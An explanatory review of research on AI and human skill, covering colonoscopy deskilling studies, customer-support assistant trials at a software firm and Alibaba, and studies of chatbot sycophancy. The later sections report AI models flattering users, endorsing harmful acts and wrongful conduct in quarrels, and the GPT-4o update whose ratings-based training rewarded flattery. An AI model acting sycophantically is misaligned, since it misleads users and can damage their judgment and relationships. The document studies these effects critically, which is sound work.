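The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from medicine, and it concerns software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, not a conversational assistant. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers introduced the software in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 procedures they did with the software off.

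The fall of six percentage points is large, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study has a baseline and a later test without AI, which measuring deskilling requires, but it has no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have caused the fall.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that other differences between the patients probably remained. She also points out that the study has no record of how long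 doctors spent inspecting the colon, which can strongly affect what they find.

The results with the software on add to the doubt. Doctors found growths in 25.3 percent of those procedures, higher than with it off but below the old rate of 28.4 percent. Many randomized trials have found that such software raises detection, so if doctors had only become worse at working without it, the rate with it on should be at least as high as before. A change in the patients or a general decline in doctors' attention would explain lower rates in both groups, and the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 percent is small enough that it could be due to chance.

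Two other objections are weaker. The first, from critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, is that the drop in the average number of growths found per procedure was not statistically significant. But the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 percent, about the same proportion as the main result, and this measure is noisier. The second is that detection rates fell most at the centers where they had started highest, as they would if those early rates had been partly luck. This can explain why rates fell more at some centers than at others, but rates at the other centers should then have risen, and they fell at all four.

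Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change over a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to lose a skill within three months of getting the software. If the software did cause the fall, a change in attention is a better explanation. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, a habit they could presumably break faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

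In their 2025 letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practice spotting growths less because the software does it, and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They think this is safe if hospitals also schedule regular practice with the software off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that researchers now need rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

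A later study with a better design did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

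| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier procedures) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23, so a fairly serious loss remains possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have barely relied on it, which would have given them little chance to become dependent.

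The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. They did not get worse, so there is no sign of deskilling. But they were still learning, and on average about 17 months passed between their procedures in the first phase and those in the last, so one might have expected them to improve. Without a comparison group of trainees who never had the software, the flat result could mean either that the software did them no harm or that it kept them from improving.

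## Overreliance in customer support

Overreliance occurs when a person follows an assistant's bad advice even though her own judgment would have served her better. It can do harm on a single occasion, without changing anyone's skill. Customer support is a good place to look for it because companies log what the assistant suggested, what the worker sent and whether the customer came back.

### Measuring overreliance

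Researchers can't detect overreliance just by counting how often people follow an assistant, because following good advice is sensible. They need to measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. For example, two support agents might each receive 100 suggestions, 80 correct and 20 incorrect.

| | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Followed in total |
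|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76 |
| Agent B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76 |

A usage log would show no difference between Agent A and Agent B, even though Agent A can tell good suggestions from bad ones and Agent B sends 16 wrong replies and rejects 20 right ones.

Even 16 overstates Agent B's overreliance if she would have made some of those mistakes without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which a person changed a correct first answer to match wrong advice. By that measure, if Agent B would have got 10 of the 16 right by herself, she overrelied 10 times. Researchers can only know this if they record her answer before she sees the advice, which is easy in a laboratory but rarely happens at work.

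People can also get better results by following an assistant more, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. Those given the extra information followed more of the right advice (77.4 percent, compared with 67.8), but they also followed more of the wrong advice (64.6 percent, compared with 56.2), though the latter difference could be due to chance. They responded correctly to 66.9 percent of the advice, compared with 61.8 percent for the others, mainly because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only 40 percent of the time and both groups had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the group with extra information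 would have done slightly worse, at 52.2 percent compared with 53.4.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) argues that neither trust in an AI nor agreement with it shows whether people rely on it appropriately. It reviews 22 studies that used better measures, but 20 of them tested novices, so the studies are weak evidence about people doing their own jobs.

Overreliance also differs from overdependence. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a failure of judgment in a single instance, and overdependence as a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own thinking and learning. Either can occur without the other. A support agent might send a customer a wrong answer from the assistant on her first day using it. Another might use it for every reply for a year, send only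 correct answers, and then be unable to work when it fails.

### Skilled agents who followed more suggestions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the staggered rollout of an AI assistant at a business software company. The company's 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, used chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses. The assistant used a model from OpenAI's GPT family to suggest replies and relevant documents, and agents could ignore or edit its suggestions. The company introduced it mainly in fall 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT was released.

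The order of the rollout was not random, because managers chose which agents to train and when. To reduce this problem, the researchers also estimated the effect using the date each agent's team first got the assistant, which a manager's opinion of one agent is less likely to affect. This estimate was larger than the main one, so managers' choices probably do not explain the 15 percent rise in productivity.

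That rise was from 1.97 resolved issues per hour to about 2.27. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth did not gain. The most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of issues, and their customer satisfaction fell slightly. Yet they increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else.

This looks like overreliance, a possibility Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise themselves. A top agent may stop writing her own, better reply when an adequate one is on the screen. But the researchers did not record which suggestions were wrong or what the agents would have written instead. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the agents may instead have failed to adapt the suggestions to their own expertise. The agents may also have chosen adequate replies deliberately, since these save them effort and it is mostly the customer who is worse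 off.

Some of the fall in quality might have happened without the assistant, because the researchers ranked agents by their recent performance, and people with unusually good recent scores tend to do less well afterward. They checked for this by tracking issues resolved per hour, which rose at every skill level, but that check does not cover the two quality measures that fell.

### When the assistant stopped working

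The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or a few hours. On September 10, 2020, an engineer's test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions, usually 30 to 40 percent, rose to almost 100 percent. Agents then had to work without it, much like the people in the fraction experiments who lost GPT-5 without warning, but the agents were serving real customers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during large outages of the assistant with the length of chats before agents had it. If the assistant had eroded agents' skill, chats during outages should have taken longer. One month after getting the assistant, agents were hardly faster during outages than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement came from agents who had followed suggestions closely in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions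 were no faster during outages, even after long access. Agents may have learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

The outage data are the main field evidence against the claim that assistants generally deskill the people who use them. They make a widespread loss of skill within a few months unlikely, at least in this job, but they are weaker evidence of how much the agents learned. Compared with before the assistant was introduced, chats were about 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages, but only 10 to 15 percent shorter when the assistant was working. Losing the tool is unlikely to have made agents faster. Outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the customers who wrote in during them may have had easier problems. Some agents also kept receiving suggestions during an outage, so the outage figures may include some assisted chats.

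The analysis does not rule out several kinds of harm. Chat length was the only main outcome, because the company did not record whether each chat solved the problem. Agents could have finished sooner by giving worse answers. The researchers split the outage results by how closely agents followed suggestions, but not by skill, so the average could hide a decline among the best agents, who had the most skill to lose.

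The analysis is also a poor test of never-skilling, where workers never learn to do the job alone. The agents who might have been affected had the assistant from their first day, so they had no earlier chats for comparison. The data also would not show a loss of skill over several years.

### Suggestions for new agents at Alibaba

Two randomized field trials at Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company, avoid the problem of managers choosing who gets the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran from January 23 to February 19, 2024, with 5,940 support agents in their first year. Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an assistant that used its Qwen language models. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit or ignore.

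Offering the assistant reduced the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, from an average of 3.46, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35 percent. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

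Agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats, so the estimated effects of use are larger. Going from no use to use in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points and shorten chats by 4.1 percent, but would still not change repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant made conversations quicker and smoother without changing what company rules allowed agents to do for the customer.

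As at the American company, the best agents appeared to get worse. Among the fifth of agents with the highest earlier ratings, the offer lowered ratings by an estimated 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. In the lowest-rated fifth, ratings rose by 0.81 points.

These estimates may partly reflect luck. An average agent received about 33 ratings in four weeks, so chance alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points. Agents who entered the top group after one good month would tend to score lower in the next, with or without an assistant. Comparing them with top-rated agents in the control group would remove this effect, but the model that Ni and colleagues describe appears to adjust only for changes common to all agents. The estimates are also close to the raw changes among agents who had the assistant, whose ratings rose by 0.80 points in the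 bottom group and fell by 0.16 in the top group. The harm to the best agents and the benefit to the weakest are therefore both probably smaller than estimated.

This trial comes closest to measuring overreliance in the field. Ni and colleagues compared the type of problem each suggestion implied, such as a refund or an exchange, with the type the agent recorded at the end of the chat.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Used the suggestion when the types matched | Used it when they did not match |
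|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |
| All agents | 22.8% | 19.1% |

The best agents used suggestions less than half as often as the lowest-rated agents and were about as selective, so the researchers reasonably found little support for overreliance as the cause of the best agents' decline. The small gap between the columns is still striking, because it means agents in general used mismatched suggestions almost as often as matching ones.

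Many of the mismatches were probably harmless, so they are not clear evidence of widespread overreliance. The researchers sorted suggestions by keyword and counted some general remarks, such as an offer of help, as mismatches. A suggestion could also match the type of problem and still propose the wrong solution. For a better measure, experienced reviewers could judge a sample of suggestions without knowing which ones the agents had used.

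Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' work instead. Agents handled almost three chats at a time on average. When the best agents used the assistant, they spent an estimated 27 percent more time away from a given chat (a marginally significant estimate), replied more slowly after the diagnosis, and had more customers return within ten minutes. If this explanation is right, divided attention made service worse, which could happen even if every suggestion were correct.

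### Supervising an AI that talks to customers

Alibaba's other trial, in August 2024, gave the AI much more independence. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 647 workers and 680,676 chats, including two weeks of chats before the trial. The company used an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks itself instead of only suggesting what to do. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent while it dealt directly with customers who had standard problems. These workers still handled their other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

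Only 5.8 percent of chats were suitable for the AI agent. These chats became about 15.5 percent shorter. (Wang and colleagues give 16.8 percent, but that is a change in the logarithm of chat length.) Customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on the five-point scale. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points, so a small increase is plausible.

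The workers' other chats became 1.8 percent shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, probably because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, the change in ratings was not significant, so a company that looked only at its overall average would have missed the fall in ratings among customers who dealt with the AI agent.

Workers could take over from the AI agent at any time. Software also handed them a chat when it detected a request beyond the AI agent's abilities or signs that the customer was frustrated. Wang and colleagues matched each kind of transferred chat with similar chats that control workers had handled from start to finish.

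| How the chat went | Share of chats | Chat length | Rating | Repeat contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 |
| Software detected a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | −0.01 | +0.4 |
| Worker stepped in on her own initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 |

Human takeover worked well for technical problems because the customer needed something the AI agent could not do, and the worker arrived early enough to do it. These chats took longer than if a person had handled them throughout, but customers were about as satisfied and no more likely to return.

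It worked less well for frustrated customers. The software tended to hand them over late in the chat, after a bad experience, so the worker had to repair the conversation as well as solve the problem. Workers also seem to have made less effort in these cases. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 for technical problems. According to an AI model's scoring of the transcripts, they took the initiative in 44 percent of these chats, compared with 58 percent of the technical ones, and were less active in seeking information and offering solutions, but showed about as much empathy.

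Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when they think a chat is beyond saving. There may also have been less left to say because the handover came so late. An earlier field experiment also suggests that angry customers are hard to win back. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes this year-long study by Zhang and Narayandas, which covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. According to Wang and colleagues, AI assistance in that study performed poorly when agents were recovering from an earlier service failure.

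The comparisons in the table are weaker evidence than the trial's main results, because Alibaba did not randomize how chats ended. The researchers matched chats on features such as the customer's first message, but some customers who start politely would become frustrated with anyone. Many of these people are in the group with detected frustration, and they are matched with a group that includes customers who stayed calm. This mismatch probably exaggerates the harm from late takeover. To test whether earlier takeover helps, Alibaba could randomly vary how much frustration the software must detect before it calls a worker.

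The same problem makes the result more convincing for chats that the AI agent finished alone. These chats went smoothly enough that nobody intervened, yet their ratings still fell by 0.86 points. Given their share of chats, they account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, so better takeovers alone would not prevent most of it. Since repeat contacts did not rise in these chats, Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI agent communicated, not its solutions.

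Most of this harm is worse service rather than overreliance, since the company decided which chats to give the AI agent and customers were the ones harmed. A worker would have overrelied on the AI agent if she saw a chat going wrong and let it continue when she could have done better. Late handovers may include such cases, but the study does not establish how closely workers were watching, and they had other customers to serve.

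### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Whether these deployments were successful depends on what the researchers measured.

| | Speed | Customer rating | Problem solved | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: suggestions | 15% more issues resolved per hour | No clear change; small fall for the most skilled | No significant change in share resolved; small fall for the most skilled | Faster than before in outages |
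| Ni and colleagues: suggestions | Chats 1.1% shorter | +0.04 points | No change in repeat contacts | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues: AI agent, suitable chats only | Chats about 15.5% shorter | −0.41 points | Repeat contacts up 2.3 points, not significant | Not measured |

All three look successful when measured by speed. Customer ratings are better for suggestions to human agents than for an AI agent that talks to customers directly. Neither Alibaba system made much difference to repeat contacts.

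Customer ratings and repeat contacts can both mislead. Ratings partly measure whether a conversation was pleasant, so flattery can raise them. Repeat contacts better reflect whether the company solved the problem, but a customer who gives up may never write again. Neither measure can detect overreliance without a record of which of the assistant's suggestions were wrong.

The Alibaba trials also provide no evidence about later skill. Neither included a test without AI, and the company gave the system to everyone the day after each trial ended, which removed the comparison group. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise an AI agent may gradually lose their skill at serving customers. Their trial was unlikely to detect this because it lasted 17 days and the workers still handled most of their chats themselves.

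## Sycophancy and the limits of asking users what they like

Ratings are least reliable when people reward an assistant for taking their side. An assistant that tells a user she handled a quarrel with a friend badly may get a lower rating than one that blames the friend, even if the criticism would have saved the friendship. A company that trains and tests its models on ratings can therefore end up rewarding sycophancy, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

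Researchers have since tested whether sycophancy changes people's judgments and relationships, and whether people really prefer it. Their studies were online experiments with recruited participants, not product deployments, although some lasted for weeks.

### Claims, conduct and feelings

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's false statements, endorsing her conduct or affirming her feelings. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has stopped repaying a loan from her brother. She believes that loans between relatives are never legally binding and is hurt that he keeps asking for the money. The assistant could agree with her about the law, tell her she was right to stop paying, or say that her hurt is understandable. It could also correct her about the law but still tell her she was right to stop paying. A test that checked only for agreement with false statements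 would give that last answer a perfect score, even though the answer might end her relationship with her brother.

Researchers can check a false statement against the facts. To judge a user's conduct in a conflict with her brother, they have to ask other people who was in the wrong. Responses to her feelings are harder still to assess. She is hurt whether or not her brother did anything wrong, and acknowledging her hurt may be ordinary kindness. It becomes sycophancy if the assistant treats her hurt as proof that she is right.

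How a study defines sycophancy can reverse its result. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, compare two benchmarks that tested Google's Gemini. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's view in personal advice, ranked it the least sycophantic. Both rankings could be correct, and a company could choose whichever made its model look better.

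Most research on sycophancy has focused on facts. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a checkable error, and 11 covered open validation of emotions. The researchers also surveyed 106 experts, 94 percent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. But when the experts rated 24 specific behaviors, differences between the behaviors explained only about 18 percent of the variation in ratings. The rest came from differences between the experts and from chance. The experts generally recognized unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but not a deferential tone or softened criticism.

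Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues that separated the effects of validating language and one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. If that holds generally, a user's rating mostly reflects how pleasant the validation was, and a company could remove the flattery but leave in the one-sided facts that distort people's views.

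### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI uses several reward signals to score its models' answers during training. For the April update to GPT-4o, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

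Offline evaluations generally looked good before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then A/B tested the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the version labeled "HH" inside the company won because users returned more often.

Some of the experienced staff who try out each model before release had doubts. According to OpenAI, they said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The Decoder reports a much clearer warning, saying that the team responsible for the model's tone called HH too sycophantic. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the results from users were good.

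OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In a longer account on May 2, it said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

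The A/B test was randomized, and it may have correctly found that users preferred the new version. It missed the problem because its outcome measures were ratings and usage. A user whom the assistant had encouraged to quit her job on impulse might well have given it a thumbs-up and come back the next day. OpenAI had also just trained the model to earn good ratings. If that training had taught the model to flatter people, a test based on ratings would have counted the flattery as an improvement.

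The result does not prove that users liked the flattery, because the update changed several things at once. Users also helped expose the problem after the release, when OpenAI was monitoring their feedback among other signals. A thumbs-up rates one answer, but someone who looks back over many answers can notice that the assistant praises everything. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found people testing ChatGPT, for example by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Asking users can therefore reveal sycophancy, but a company has to ask about the pattern across many answers, and some users will never notice it.

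### Measuring sycophancy in live use

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over bad behavior even if the A/B test looked good. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported on sycophancy in live use. The company had graded a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell 64 percent, from 0.145 to 0.052.

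This was a better use of an A/B test than the one in April, because grading the answers does not depend on users noticing or minding the flattery. However, OpenAI reported only the relative change in live use, so a fall of 69 percent could mean a drop from 10 percent of answers to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. If the graders in training and testing missed the same kinds of flattery, the model could have learned to flatter people in those ways. The test also did not measure what users believed or did after reading the answers.

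Users who missed GPT-4o soon pushed OpenAI in the other direction. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that the company made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, adding phrases such as "Good question," and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That result is reassuring only if the tests counted unearned praise.

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the assistant and for responses to users in mental distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18, but warns that these tests use unusually difficult cases and do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

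In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports that its Claude models were sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The overall rate can therefore be low even when sycophancy is common on subjects where people have much to lose. These rates are observational and, like OpenAI's, describe the assistant's answers, not their effects.

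### Advice about quarrels

To find out whether sycophancy affects people, researchers have to assign it at random and measure how people respond. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, after an offline evaluation of 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

In the offline evaluation, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, on average. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

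- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher.
- On Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's conduct 51 percent of the time.
- On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

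The 49 percent is probably a difference in percentage points. It matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase is undefined for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. That zero also exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers selected posts with unfavorable verdicts. A fresh group of readers would probably have sided with a few of the writers. Cheng and colleagues also tried other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers, and reached the same conclusion.

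They then ran three online experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

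| | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

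The replies that made people less willing to apologize also earned higher ratings and more trust, and made people more likely to say they would use the assistant. An A/B test judged by those measures would have favored the sycophantic version.

Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not significantly change its effect on their judgment. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to their judgment either, so neither a warning label nor a less friendly tone looks like a promising remedy.

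The live chat is the closest of the three to ordinary use, and it produced the smallest effects. Those effects are also the hardest to interpret as harm, because nobody established who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right and would have lost nothing by not apologizing. In the imagined dilemmas, other people had at least judged the conduct wrong.

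A more serious problem is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison. The other group received criticism, so the gap could arise because affirmation made people stubborn, criticism made them contrite, or both. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The comparison is still useful to developers, because the sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. It suggests that a more critical assistant would make people more willing to apologize. It does not suggest that using a commercial assistant makes people less willing to apologize than using no assistant.

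The main outcomes were also intentions rather than behavior. The researchers had participants write a letter to the other person, which is closer to behavior. About 75 percent of people in the critical condition apologized or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50 percent in the sycophantic condition. The researchers did not check whether anyone apologized in real life afterward.

### Three weeks of affirmation

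Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral comparison and a longer period of use. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

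The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from the AI, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
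| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. An effect of this size would put the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The researchers suggest that people judged their friends against an AI that understood them effortlessly. Participants felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one.

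The result for satisfaction is only suggestive. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, one of many that the researchers measured, and three of their four main outcomes showed no significant effect. The result also compares only two kinds of AI, because the group without a chatbot did not complete the weekly surveys that covered social satisfaction. The trial therefore does not establish that people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

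The conditions differed from ordinary use in ways that could have made the effect larger or smaller. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering or had done something unwise, which gave sycophancy more chance to do harm. They also used a second AI step to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers, so that chatbot was probably less affirming than most products. But the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, and three weeks is short compared with how long people use commercial assistants. A difference of 0.19 points would matter little to one person. It could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it persisted, but nobody yet knows whether it would.

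In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether one conversation about a conflict turned people against the other person. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologize, but the result strengthens the suspicion that criticism in Cheng and colleagues' comparison group caused part of the effect they found.

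Another experiment measured preference directly by having five hundred people talk briefly with all three chatbots, without being told which was which, and choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The participants had not been in the three-week trial and exchanged only a few messages with each chatbot, so their choices reflect first impressions.

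### How liking changes over a month

First impressions can overstate how much people will like an assistant later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal calculations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model to make some versions act more like a friend, with humor, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, and others more formal and distant. This warmth overlaps with sycophancy but differs from it, because a friendly assistant can still disagree with the user.

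In the first conversation, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. The friendlier versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

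After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this would correct part of the error, since the extra appeal of the friendlier versions faded. But a company that measured continued use instead could mistake growing attachment for lasting benefit.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also ran a four-week trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each participant a text version, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and asked them to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence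 on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

An earlier analysis, from March 2025, reported that people given the voice versions ended up less lonely and less dependent than people given text. That analysis adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot each day. But the version probably affected how long people used it, since they averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compared unusually heavy text users with typical users of the engaging voice. This undid some of the balance that randomization had created, so the later finding of no effect is more credible.

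People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, whichever version they had, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But they chose how much to use it, and someone going through a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

Fang and colleagues varied voice and topic, not how readily the chatbot agreed with people, so their null result is no reason to dismiss the findings about sycophancy. It also isn't strong evidence that heavy use is safe. Participants, who were paid $100 according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), averaged only about five minutes a day, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

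### Whether people want more sycophancy

Two experiments from late 2026 suggest that people prefer more flattery only up to a point. If they always preferred more, companies competing for good ratings would keep adding it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behavior with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a benchmark in which a simulated user repeatedly disputes the model's answers, accuracy was 82 percent for the objective version, 60 percent for the default and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. The researchers then randomly assigned the versions to 200 people who discussed policy questions and 198 who wanted feedback on emails they had written.

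Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably, so less useful help does not explain the objective version's lower ratings. But with about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality.

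The participants were reacting to an assistant instructed to point out problems in their reasoning, not to accuracy itself. The accuracy scores came from separate factual questions, whereas a discussion of the four-day workweek has no correct answer. A more tactful version of the assistant might have lost less approval without being less accurate.

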